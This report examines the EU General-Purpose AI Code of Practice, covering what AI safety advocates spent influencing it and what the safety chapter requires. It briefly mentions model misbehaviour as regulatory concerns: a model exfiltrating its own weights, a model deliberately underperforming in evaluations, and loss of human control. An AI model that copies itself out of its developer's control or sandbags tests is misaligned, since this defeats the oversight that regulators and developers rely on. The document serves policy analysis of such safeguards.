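# What AI safety advocates gained from their work on the EU general-purpose AI code of practice, and what it cost

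## The code of practice and the groups that tried to shape it

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary rulebook for companies that develop large AI models and offer them in the European Union. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published it on 10 July 2025. Companies that sign and follow the code can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Thirteen independent experts wrote the text between September 2024 and July 2025, with comments from more than a thousand companies, nonprofits, academics and public bodies.

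During those months a small set of nonprofits, researchers and funders concerned mainly with catastrophic risk from advanced AI put staff and money into the drafting and into advocacy in Brussels. These safety advocates, as distinct from groups working on fundamental rights, copyright or consumer protection, hoped to turn a few general clauses of the Act into specific duties. No one has published an audited account of what they gained. The question became more pressing in 2025, when the US federal government turned against AI safety regulation and the field had to decide again how much of its policy staff should work in Europe.

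### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Much of it concerns particular uses of AI, such as hiring or medical devices. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can perform a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into many products. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. The chapter's duties fall on the provider, the company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market.

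Article 53, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces in its July 2026 wording, applies to all providers. They must keep technical documentation, including test results, ready for the AI Office, the Commission unit that organised the drafting of the code and now enforces these rules. They must also give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the model's training content. Providers that release a model openly under a free licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model carries systemic risk.

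Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm arising from the capabilities of the most advanced models. Article 55 adds heavier duties for the providers of those models, who must:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave);
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
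- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

In its guidelines for providers, the European Commission (2025) interprets the duty to report incidents broadly enough to cover serious security breaches, including "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own parameters out of the company's control.

A model falls under Article 55 if it has "high-impact capabilities". The law presumes that it does if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) reports that the drafters wanted the strictest rules to cover 5 to 15 providers at any time, but that the threshold caught about 33 models in July 2025. One company can have several models above the threshold, so the mismatch may be smaller than these numbers suggest.

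### Why the detail went into a code

The four duties of Article 55 fill about 120 words. They do not specify which risks a company must test for, how often, who does the testing or what result should stop a release. Whoever filled those gaps would decide most of what the law meant in practice, at least for its first years.

The EU normally leaves such detail to its standards bodies. Soder and Prović (who works at the AI Office) point out that this can take years, but the duties were due to apply twelve months after the Act entered into force. Article 56 (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 56*) therefore gave the AI Office until 2 May 2025 to get a code ready. If no adequate code existed by 2 August 2025, the Commission could write common rules itself.

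The idea of a code seems to go back to a paper that the French, German and Italian governments circulated in November 2023. They opposed untested statutory rules for general-purpose AI models and preferred self-regulation through codes of conduct. So the code that safety advocates later worked on probably began as a way to soften the law.

### What a signature does in law

The code adds no duties to those in the Act, which bind companies whether or not they sign the code. On 1 August 2025 the European Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, published their finding that the code was adequate, and from then on signatories could rely on it to demonstrate compliance with Articles 53 and 55. The Commission also promised to focus its enforcement on whether signatories keep to the code, and it may treat their commitments as a mitigating factor when it sets a fine.

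Signing the code does not, however, bring a presumption of conformity, under which the regulator starts from the assumption that the company complies. Only harmonised standards do that, and nobody has yet written them for these models. Codes of practice have "limited legal effect", according to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026. A signatory may withdraw at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, and when the text changes the AI Office will invite signatories to sign again. Companies can also sign individual chapters. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the Safety and Security chapter (the safety chapter from here on), which the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes as relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. xAI has to prove compliance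 on transparency and copyright some other way.

A company that refuses to sign the code must still show that it complies with the AI Act by "alternative adequate means". The Commission expects it to explain how, for instance with a gap analysis that compares its own measures with those in the code, and warns that it may face more requests for information and for access to its models. Even companies that reject the code may therefore be compared against it, which is probably the best legal reason to think that the exact wording was worth fighting over.

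Until July 2026 the Commission could have approved the code by an implementing act, a binding decision that would have given it "general validity" throughout the EU. The amending law removed that power, so anyone who expected in 2024 that a voluntary code would later become a general rule can no longer count on that.

### The timetable

The drafters missed the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025 by about ten weeks, but they finished before the duties began to apply.

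| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 July 2024 | The AI Office calls for participants |
| 30 September 2024 | First plenary, held online |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft |
| 10 July 2025 | Final text |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin to apply to new models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers begin |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |

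For the first year, the duties were law but the European Commission could not punish a breach. In its questions and answers on the code, the Commission also said it would treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet put every commitment into practice. Since 2 August 2026 it can demand information, evaluate models itself, order a provider to reduce a risk or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The July 2026 amendment postponed the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

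### Who took part, and how

The European Commission opened the drafting to model providers, companies that build on their models, industry associations, civil society organisations, rightsholders, academics and other independent experts. Applications closed on 25 August 2024, and applicants could choose which working groups to join. Nearly 1,000 people attended the first plenary, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), and a parallel consultation drew almost 430 submissions.

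There were four working groups:

1. transparency and copyright;
2. identifying and assessing systemic risks;
3. technical measures to mitigate those risks;
4. risk management and governance inside the company.

The first group's work became the chapters on transparency and copyright. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* shows that the other three groups contributed to the safety chapter. Three of the four groups therefore worked on the chapter that applies to the fewest companies, which was also the one safety advocates cared about.

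After each draft, the groups met online and participants had two weeks to comment in writing. The thirteen experts whom the AI Office had appointed as chairs and vice-chairs then rewrote the text. They could adopt a rule that most participants disliked, whereas committees in ordinary European standard-setting look for agreement. A good argument to the right chair could therefore, in principle, outweigh many objections.

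Model providers had better access than anyone else. Article 56 lets the AI Office invite them to "participate" in drawing up a code, while civil society, academia and others "may support the process". The European Commission held separate workshops for providers with the chairs under Chatham House rules, which let those present use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Other participants received high-level minutes.

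By the end, the Commission counted more than 1,400 participants, 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops, or little more than one written submission per participant. Nobody has published how the submissions were distributed, but few organisations probably had the staff to answer every draft in detail, so small specialist groups could reasonably hope for more influence than their size would suggest.

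### The safety advocates and the other camps

"Safety advocate" is not an official category, though the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) does list "AI safety experts" separately from rightsholders and civil society organisations. What puts a group in the category is its main concern. A researcher on a provider's payroll belongs with industry, however worried about catastrophe that researcher may be. Five organisations recur:

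- The Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI. It also runs a reference website on the AI Act, where the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains the code's commitments in plain language.
- The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance.
- SaferAI, a French nonprofit that specialises in risk management for AI companies.
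- Pour Demain, a Swiss think tank with an EU policy team. Two of its people, Farrell and Shamir (2024), in *An introduction to Codes of Practice for the AI Act*, explained the process to outsiders a month after the first plenary.
- The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation.

These groups wanted providers to test for dangers such as help with biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks and the loss of human control over an AI system. They also wanted providers to decide in advance which test results would stop a release, and to let outsiders check their work.

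Rights groups focused on harms that AI already causes or could soon cause to individuals and public life, such as discrimination, surveillance and election manipulation. They wanted these included among the risks that every provider of an advanced model must assess. They and the AI safety advocates shared an interest in outside scrutiny but could compete over the list of risks, because each added category requires more testing and gives companies another reason to call the code unworkable.

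Rightsholders such as publishers and musicians fought over separate issues, mostly what providers disclose about training data and how they respect a rightsholder's refusal to let them use a work. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Kicks Off Development of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes civil society pressing for stronger copyright disclosure and industry objecting that it was not feasible.

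Industry broadly wanted duties that it could meet without delaying releases or exposing trade secrets, and nothing beyond the Act itself. But companies' interests differed. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading US developers, had already published safety frameworks, documents in which a company states which risks it tests for, what level of risk leads it to act, and how it responds. A rule that every provider of an advanced model must have one would require little change from them and would bind their rivals. This makes it harder to attribute any safety provision in the code to requests from nonprofits.

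In 2024 the EU looked like a good place for safety advocates to focus their efforts. It had already passed binding duties for the most advanced models and was set to decide within a year what those duties would require, in a process that nonprofits could join. The leading American developers would have to meet the duties to sell in Europe, so a paragraph in the code might change the behavior of companies that a small nonprofit had no other way to influence.

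### Five links between spending and safety

Whether the investment paid depends on a chain with five links:

1. Cost: what the advocates spent in money and working time, including what the same people could have done elsewhere.
2. Text: whether the final code contains provisions that would reduce catastrophic risk if companies followed them.
3. Credit: how much of that text would be missing without the advocates' work. This is their credit share.
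4. Conduct: whether companies changed what they do, and whether the AI Office makes them.
5. Reach: whether the change extends beyond the European market.

The links after cost are multiplied together. Suppose, for illustration, that the advocates deserve one fifth of the credit for a provision, and that a quarter of the companies it covers change their behaviour because of it. The advocates' work then achieves one twentieth of what it would if they deserved all the credit and every company followed the provision. If no company changes its behaviour, the result is zero, however well the provision is written and however much of the credit the advocates deserve.

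The code's reach beyond Europe matters because the harm at issue can cross borders. A copyright rule that works only in Europe still protects authors there, but if a company added safeguards only to the version of its AI it sells in Europe, someone could use the version sold elsewhere to help start a pandemic that spreads to Europe.

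## What the advocates spent in money and staff

Safety advocates probably spent between €1 million and €5 million on the code during the ten months of drafting, most of it on salaries. The range is wide because their register entries, annual reports and grant pages have no separate line for the code. Any estimate has to rely on what the groups declared about their EU work in general, and on guesses about how many people worked on the code and what each of them cost.

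### What each group declared

The Future of Life Institute gave the most specific figure, reporting that it spent €446,619 on EU advocacy in 2024. The figure comes from its entry in the EU Transparency Register, where organisations that lobby the EU institutions describe their activities, and covers staff salaries and the fees of a consultancy, Dentons Global Advisors. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute — Lobbying Spend* (2026), which quotes the entry, lists six people amounting to 3.25 full-time equivalents (one is a person working full time for a year), or about €137,000 per full-time equivalent. The wiki had previously recorded five people and 2.5 full-time equivalents, which would raise the cost to about €179,000 per full-time equivalent. The entry probably changed between the two readings.

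EU advocacy was a small part of the Future of Life Institute's work. The institute spent about $17 million in 2024, according to its *Finances*, with 49% going to other organisations as grants and 20% to its own personnel. The €446,619 it spent on EU work was about $480,000 at $1.08 to the euro, roughly the average rate that year, or a little under 3% of the total. According to its *Annual Report 2024* (2026), its policy staff also worked on SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most advanced models, which the governor vetoed; conferences on autonomous weapons in Sierra Leone and Austria; a campaign to ban deepfakes; and an index that rated six AI companies on safety. The EU projects the report highlights are a reference website on the AI Act and a newsletter about the law. Companies can use both as easily as campaigners can, so some of the EU spending may have paid for public information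 rather than persuasion.

LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* (2024) preserves the group's register entry as of 23 September 2024, a week before the first plenary. The entry gives a total budget of €1,990,992 for 2023 but no lobbying costs. Four people, including the executive director and the director for European AI governance, worked on EU AI policy. One worked on it at three-quarters time, two at half time and one at a quarter, or two full-time equivalents in total. If their time cost as much as the Future of Life Institute's, EU work took about €275,000, or 14% of the budget. The group listed the consultation on the code among its targets, along with the AI Act and a proposed directive on liability for AI.

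The figure is missing because the register's rules changed in September 2021. Non-commercial organisations now report their total budget, while companies report their lobbying costs. The Future of Life Institute gave its lobbying costs voluntarily, in a box for additional remarks. LobbyFacts, a project that archives the register, wants everyone to declare lobbying costs so that readers can compare them.

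GovAI is larger, and the code was a smaller part of its work. GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) gives expenses of $6.07 million, about 60% of them for staff, and growth from about 20 to 30 full-time staff over the year. Its director of policy and research, Markus Anderljung, became one of the vice-chairs who drafted the code's rules for models with systemic risk. He served as an independent expert, not as GovAI's delegate, but GovAI still had less of his time. Other staff advised the Commission's Joint Research Centre on which models the AI Act covers. That year GovAI also advised the British government, the OECD and several AI companies on their safety frameworks.

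SaferAI has disclosed only that it has several institutional and private funders from the AI safety field, and has not published a full list. On Manifund, a website where grantmakers publish their reasoning, it asked for $300,000 to hire machine-learning researchers and research assistants, buy more hours from part-time senior staff, and put its founder and executive director, Siméon Campos, on the payroll. Campos had drawn no salary and lived on other grants. The leadership thought SaferAI could use more than €2 million in all.

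Adam Gleave, an AI safety researcher, had about $125,000 left in a grant budget on the site and gave most of it to SaferAI. Gleave's main reason was that SaferAI, founded in 2023, had quickly become a reputable source on risk management and standards and had the contacts to get its research to policymakers. But its leaders were inexperienced, it was growing fast, and it was working on standards, company ratings and policy advice at once. Gleave also warned that AI companies lobby to obstruct standards proposed by civil society, so SaferAI could do good work and still achieve little. Gleave had not searched widely for alternatives and did not call the grant the best use of the money. Few funders have publicly explained why they backed one of these groups. Gleave did, but was judging SaferAI as a whole, and the code was one of its several projects.

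### Money for training people

Open Philanthropy, a large American funder of AI safety work that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, also paid to train people for careers in European AI policy. Good Ventures, the foundation behind much of its grantmaking, lists two grants totalling $1,493,840 to the Talos Network, which runs a fellowship for such careers. An earlier grant of $662,378, listed in Open Philanthropy's *Talos Network General Support*, brings the total to about $2.16 million. Open Philanthropy's *Training for Good Operating Costs and EU Tech Policy Fellowship* lists a separate grant of $461,069 for a seven-month programme. Its *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales AI Policy Work* lists $110,000 for research and science diplomacy in the EU and Latin America.

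The Talos Network takes about 50 people a year through an eight-week reading group and a week in Brussels. It then pays for the best of them to work for six months at a think tank, government or international organisation. A junior placement costs €20,000 and a twelve-month senior one €50,000. The Future of Life Institute, The Future Society, SaferAI and Pour Demain have all hosted fellows, so Talos may have paid some of the people working at each of them.

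By Talos's count, 58 of its 83 alumni from 2022 to 2025 (70%) moved into jobs that contribute directly to AI policy and safety, some of them at the AI Office. A commenter on its appeal for donations asked whether these alumni reduce the risk from AI more than the people who would otherwise have got the jobs. The 70% rate doesn't measure that difference, because somebody would have filled most of those posts anyway.

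Most of this training money does not belong in the cost of the code. A fellow who joined the AI Office in 2025 may spend years on enforcement, and many other fellows work on different laws or in different countries. Counting an arbitrary fifth of the $2.16 million toward the code would add about €400,000.

### Why whole budgets mislead

Treating the advocates' total annual spending as spending on the code could easily give a figure ten times too high. The latest annual totals for the Future of Life Institute, The Future Society and GovAI add up to about €23 million, or more than €30 million with the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank.

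The Centre for Future Generations' *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists spending of €7,282,136 and a staff of 35 full-time equivalents. AI is one of its four main programmes; the others deal with brain technology, biotechnology and deliberate cooling of the climate. Its AI team campaigned mostly for a "CERN for AI", a European research institution modelled on the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. The team also tracked how the EU enforces its digital laws, including the AI Act. That work may have helped AI safety in other ways, but very little of the €7.28 million can have gone into the text of the code.

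Grants between the groups create a second error. The Future of Life Institute gave The Future Society €365,000 in 2023, equal to 18% of the recipient's budget. Somebody who adds the two organisations' budgets for that year counts the same money as spending twice. The other large contributions came from:

- DALHAP Investments, €750,000;
- the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, €377,000;
- the Laidir Foundation, €274,000;
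- the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, €155,000.

These five donors gave the equivalent of 96% of The Future Society's budget, so adding their grants to the group's own spending would nearly double its apparent cost. The overlap can also go both ways. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *Talos Network* (2026) records a $129,000 grant to the fellowship, which has placed fellows at the institute.

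In February 2025, halfway through the drafting, Open Philanthropy recommended $2,995,207 for GovAI, according to Longterm Wiki's *GovAI — General Support (February 2025)*. The stated purpose was research on AI governance and building up the research community. Because the money was for general support, it is hard to tell how much of it, if any, paid for work on the code.

Lobbying registers can also miss work that took place. An entry in the German parliament's register, Bundestag's *Änderungen des Verhaltenskodex für KI-Modelle für allgemeine Zwecke im Rahmen des EU-KI-Gesetzes* (2025), shows that the Future of Life Institute wanted the code to require testing by qualified, independent third parties. The entry dates from 30 June 2025, ten days before the Commission published the final text. The institute named three people who lobby in Germany but declared €0 and 0.00 full-time equivalents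 for lobbying there in all of 2025, according to Bundestag's *Future of Life Institute* (2026). It described its German work as occasional events and meetings, so the true cost was probably close to zero. A few meetings with a large member state just before publication could still have mattered.

### An estimate for ten months of drafting

The calculation multiplies the number of full-time equivalents by the annual cost of each and by ten twelfths of a year. Only two of the staff numbers come from the EU register, and the others are assumptions.

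| Group | Full-time equivalents | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 3.25 | Register entry |
| The Future Society | 2 | Register entry |
| GovAI | 1 to 3 | Assumption: part of a vice-chair's time and several researchers |
| SaferAI | 2 to 4 | Assumption: its heads of policy and standards, with help from the director |
| Pour Demain | 1 to 3 | Assumption: a small EU policy team |
| Other nonprofits, academics and fellows | 3 to 10 | Assumption, and the weakest of them |
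| Total | 12.25 to 25.25 | |

The cost per person is easier to estimate. The Future of Life Institute's was €137,000, including its consultancy. The Centre for Future Generations spent €3.9 million on staff and contractors for its 35 full-time equivalents, or about €111,000 each. GovAI's staff costs were about €135,000 per person at the same exchange rate, based on an average of 25 people. This is somewhat too high because the costs include short-term fellows whom the headcount may leave out. A range of €100,000 to €140,000 therefore seems reasonable. Junior fellows on Talos placements cost much less, about €40,000 a year.

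The low estimate is 12.25 × €100,000 × 10/12, or about €1.0 million. The high one is 25.25 × €140,000 × 10/12, or about €2.9 million.

Neither figure includes much for rent, managers, accountants or travel. The Centre for Future Generations spends about €208,000 a year in total per full-time equivalent, and GovAI about €225,000. At €225,000 a year each, 25.25 people for ten months would cost €4.7 million. A looser guess, which leaves more room for groups missing from the table, is 20 to 40 people at €100,000 to €140,000 a year. Over the same ten months, that gives €1.7 million to €4.7 million. Allowing for overheads or for more people therefore gives about the same upper estimate.

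Unpaid work adds a little. If 50 outside researchers each spent three days on each of the three drafts, they worked 450 days in total, or about two person-years, worth €200,000 to €300,000 at the same rates. The numbers of researchers and days are guesses, but even doubling them would not change the overall conclusion.

The estimate could also be too high. The two register entries cover all of the groups' EU work on AI, including the liability directive. If only half of the time in the table went into the code, the low estimate would fall to about €500,000. A larger share seems likely, because the code was the main unfinished part of the EU rules for advanced models during those months. A reasonable single figure for later calculations is €2.5 million, with a likely range of €1 million to €5 million.

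### The comparison with industry

Technology companies and their associations declare spending about €151 million a year on lobbying the EU institutions, according to calculations from the EU register by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two campaign groups that want to limit corporate influence. The total was €97 million in 2021 and €113 million in 2023, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025). Kroet (2025) reports in *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* that Meta declared €10 million, and Microsoft and Apple €7 million each. The ten largest spenders accounted for €49 million.

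The same research counted 890 full-time lobbyists, up from 699 in 2023. Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* adds that 437 of them held passes to the European Parliament. Industry's spending works out to about €170,000 per lobbyist, not far above the Future of Life Institute's €137,000. Its advantage was mostly in headcount, with 35 to 70 lobbyists for every full-time equivalent in the table above.

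But those lobbyists worked on every EU law that affects technology companies, including the rules on online platforms, competition in digital markets and data protection. The ten largest spenders include Qualcomm, Samsung and Telefónica, for which the safety chapter was at most a side issue. The companies also supply the figures themselves. LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) calls the register "riddled with inaccurate data", identifies at least 16 of 189 large declarations as implausibly high, and suspects other companies of declaring too little. The totals also depend on how much a company must spend to be counted. In 2026 the 23 biggest tech spenders declared €73 million between them, about half the total for the whole sector the year before. Corporate Europe Observatory's *When industry wish-list becomes policy* (2025) likewise cautions that an earlier ranking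 left out every company or association that declared €1 million or less.

A more useful comparison counts only industry's lobbying on the code. At €151 million a year, industry spent about €126 million on lobbying in ten months. If 2% of that went to the code, industry spent about as much on it as the advocates' €2.5 million. The actual share was probably higher, because technology companies declared 146 meetings with the Commission and 232 with members of the European Parliament in the first half of 2025, and AI rules and the code were frequent subjects. If we assume 10%, industry spent nearly €13 million, about five times as much as the advocates.

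Even that may leave out part of what companies put in. One of the separate workshops for providers was on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. An engineer who prepared for it or checked a draft against the company's own testing may not have counted those hours as lobbying. Companies almost certainly outspent the advocates, though by less than the headline totals suggest.

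### Scarce people and work left undone

A few million euros is not much for organisations that could call on large donors. The Future of Life Institute received about €38.5 million in 2025, nearly all of it in one unrestricted gift from the Lightcone Foundation. But such funding did not reach every group that could have used it. SaferAI's director, for example, worked without a salary.

Experienced people were harder to find. The Talos Network reported from early conversations with host organisations that a lack of senior staff seemed to be a major bottleneck in European AI governance. There were plenty of newcomers. GovAI received 9,700 applications for its three-month fellowships in 2024, up from 670 the year before, and took 36 fellows. But few people can read a draft rule as a lawyer would, tell whether a proposed model test is technically possible, and get the experts writing the text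 to listen. An organisation that puts one of them on the code for ten months cannot easily hire a replacement for its other projects.

GovAI spent "comparatively less time engaging with policymakers in the US" in 2024 and planned to do more American work in 2025, so work on the code may have displaced some of its work in the US. GovAI did not attribute this to the code, though, and a British organisation would probably have concentrated on Britain and the EU anyway. The drafting did not take people away from the campaign for SB 1047, because the governor vetoed that bill on 29 September 2024, the day before the first plenary. It more likely displaced research papers, advice to companies on their safety frameworks, and preparation for the next round of American state bills.

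Most of Talos's budget has come from Coefficient Giving, an American donor. Talos found that government bodies and think tanks can be wary of taking on staff paid for by a single US donor, and some have internal rules against it. A group trying to influence a European regulator may therefore benefit less from additional money from its usual donor than from the same amount from a new one.

Suppose that five of the people who worked on the code were senior specialists who each cost €140,000 a year, and that their other AI safety work would have been worth three times what they cost. The value lost over ten months, beyond their cost, would be 5 × €280,000 × 10/12, or about €1.2 million, which would raise the central estimate from €2.5 million to €3.7 million. The multiplier of three is only an illustration, because nobody has measured what these people would otherwise have achieved. With a multiplier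 of ten, the extra loss would be more than €5 million, twice the central estimate of what the advocates spent.

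## What the safety chapter requires and what was removed during drafting

The safety chapter sets out a procedure that a company completes before it releases an advanced model in the EU and continues while the model is on the market. The chapter contains ten commitments, detailed in numbered measures and four appendices. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial online edition by one of the vice-chairs who wrote the chapter, reproduces the full text. The chapter sets strict requirements for how a company examines its model but much looser ones for how much risk the company may accept.

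### From the framework to the release decision

A company starts by writing a safety framework (Commitment 1). The framework must describe how the company will assess and reduce risk, what level of risk it accepts and why, who is responsible, and when during development it will run quick tests (Measure 1.1). It must also include an estimate of when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached. The company must approve the framework at least two weeks before release and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it (Measure 1.4). Every 12 months, or sooner if something important changes, the company must check whether the framework is still adequate and whether its staff have followed it (Measure 1.3).

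The company then identifies the risks of the particular model (Commitment 2). Appendix 1.4 names four that every signatory must assess:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm: the model makes attacks or accidents with such materials much easier or much worse.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence: the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for instance on critical infrastructure.
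- Harmful manipulation: the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

A signatory must also look for other systemic risks, drawing on examples in Appendix 1.1 such as major accidents, discrimination, child sexual abuse material and concentration of power. For each risk it identifies, it writes scenarios of how the harm could happen (Measure 2.2).

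For the analysis, Commitment 3 requires the company to gather background information, test the model, work out how each scenario could unfold, and estimate the probability and severity of harm (Measures 3.1 to 3.4). Under Appendix 3, testers must try at least as hard to bring out dangerous abilities as a realistic attacker would, and must reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms. They need adequate access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. They also need enough time, and the appendix gives 20 business days as suitable for most tests.

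The company then decides whether the risks are acceptable (Commitment 4). It compares its findings with risk tiers set beforehand in its framework. For the four compulsory risks, these tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and at least one must be above the model's current level (Measure 4.1). The company adds a safety margin because tests can miss things and safeguards can fail. It may proceed with development, release or use only if it finds the risks acceptable (Measure 4.2). If it does not, it must add safeguards or restrict or withhold the model as necessary, and then assess the risks again.

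But the company itself decides what "acceptable" means. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, made this point in July 2025, and added that fixing the tiers in advance at least prevents a company from adjusting its tolerance just before a release. That may slightly overstate the protection, because a company can still change the tiers by rewriting its framework, provided that it records what it changed and why (Measure 1.3) and sends the AI Office the new version.

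### Safeguards, reports and responsibility

Commitment 5 requires safeguards but lets the company choose them, provided they can withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them. Measure 5.1 lists examples, such as filtering the training data, monitoring what users ask and what the model answers, and opening access in stages. Commitment 6 deals with theft of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the company's restrictions.

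The results go into a model report for the AI Office (Commitment 7). In it, the company must justify its claim that the risks are acceptable and state what would invalidate that justification (Measure 7.2). It must include all the relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test, and compare the risks with and without safeguards (Measure 7.3). It must also specify how it intends the model to behave, including which topics the model should refuse (Measure 7.1). The report is due by the time the model is released, but a company acting in good faith may deliver it up to 15 business days late if it sends a shorter interim report first (Measure 7.7). For its most capable models, the company must normally update the report at least every six months (Measure 7.6).

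Commitment 8 assigns responsibility inside the company. A company meets Measure 8.1 if it adopts the whole of a suggested arrangement:

- a board committee or other independent body oversees risk management;
- the executives in charge of research and products manage the risks that their departments create;
- at least one executive with no such business role monitors them;
- an audit function checks whether the system works.

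A company may divide the work differently if it can show that responsibilities are clear at every level.

A company must report serious incidents by fixed deadlines (Measure 9.3), which run from the day it learns that its model was involved. It has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (including self-exfiltration by a model), 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment or for breaches of fundamental-rights law. It must update the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved and send a final report within 60 days after that. Commitment 10 also requires it to keep records and publish some information.

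### How the main provisions changed

The chairs and vice-chairs attached notes to their drafts explaining what they had changed and why. The notes in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) also show much of what the first draft contained. The number of safety commitments fell from 19 in the second draft to 16 in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) and ten in the final text. However, the drafters merged many of the commitments and kept much of their content.

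| Provision | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External evaluation before release | Included, with little detail on who was qualified | Only if the company cannot show that the model adds no risk, or lacks expertise | Required unless the model is sufficiently safe | Required unless the model is similar to or safer than a reference model, or no evaluator can do it | Stronger, but narrower |
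| Protection of weights | One joint measure for safety and security | RAND level SL3; SL4 encouraged | At least SL3 or equivalent, and higher levels as specified | Must cover non-state attackers and insiders; no RAND level named | Similar level, narrower scope |
| Model reports | Had to match the document used for internal decisions | No need to match; due at release | One for each model | Due at release, with far more detail | Stronger |
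| Risk estimation | Used risk indicators | Rigorous, in numbers or words | In numbers where possible | Probability and severity, in numbers or words | Stronger in the third draft, then looser |
| Incident reports | Included | "Without undue delay" | "Without undue delay", on conditions set out in four measures | Within 2 to 15 days | Stronger |
| Whistleblower protection | Included | Reporting channels and protection from retaliation | No retaliation; yearly notice of any AI Office mailbox | Examples only | Much weaker |
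| Publication | Model reports | Frameworks and model reports, with redactions | Information where necessary | Summaries where necessary | Weaker |

External evaluation was the most contested of these provisions. The chairs reported that companies feared a de facto approval system, while others wanted mandatory testing before release. The second draft included a broad exception that let companies skip outside assessors if they had enough evidence that a model was no riskier than those already on the market. The final text requires outside testing by default and sets stricter conditions for the exception (Appendix 3.5). But the third draft had called for outside "systemic risk assessments", and the final text requires only outside tests of the model, so evaluators may have no say on whether the company's reasoning is sound.

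A second exemption lets a company go ahead without evaluators if it looks early for qualified ones, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and fails to appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty in its decision.

After release, outside researchers get free access to the most capable version on the market and to one with the fewest safeguards (Measure 3.5). The company may not retaliate against them if they follow certain rules, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. The second draft had suggested a 60-day wait.

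The second and third drafts used a security scale from RAND, an American research organisation. Its level SL3 is meant to stop well-resourced attackers who do not work for a state, including insiders. The final text drops the level but describes a similar attacker, a group of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. Campos, whose group SaferAI took part in the drafting, called this "essentially security level three" in *The EU Code of Practice* (2025). The wording supports that reading because, although each company defines its own security goal, the goal must include such attackers and insiders, and the glossary treats anything introduced by "including" as a minimum.

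The drafters narrowed what companies must protect. Earlier versions covered unreleased algorithmic insights as well as weights, and the third draft added training data and code. The detailed protections in the final Appendix 4 are mostly about weights. The second draft also called for frequent security reviews by an accredited third party, but the final text requires these only if the company's own expertise is inadequate. Commitment 6 also exempts any model less capable than one that anybody can already download, which makes sense because a thief would gain little from stealing it.

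The requirements for risk estimation were strictest in the third draft, under which companies had to give numbers where possible and make their best efforts to do so for the main risks. Under the final Measure 3.4, a company must estimate both probability and severity, but a label such as "moderate" can be enough. Companies may, but don't have to, produce an estimate like the one Campos gave as an example, a 1 to 10% chance that someone misuses a company's model to kill more than a thousand people.

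Incident reporting is the clearest gain. In the second draft, the chairs let companies decide what "undue delay" meant. The drafters extended how long companies must keep incident records from 12 months to five years.

The model report grew longer but lost the first draft's requirement that it match what the company used for its own decision. Some respondents had warned that, under this requirement, lawyers would want to approve research on risks before staff could begin it. That worry is plausible, but without the requirement a company can more easily write one account for its managers and another for the regulator.

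### What the drafters took out

Whistleblower protection was in the first three drafts but not in the fourth, and Campos called its omission one of the code's biggest failures. Commitment 18 of the second draft required companies with more than 50 employees to set up confidential reporting channels, acknowledge a report within seven days, respond within three months and protect the person who made it. Most of this restated the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive. The third draft was shorter but went further in one respect, with companies promising not to retaliate against "any worker" who told the AI Office about systemic risks.

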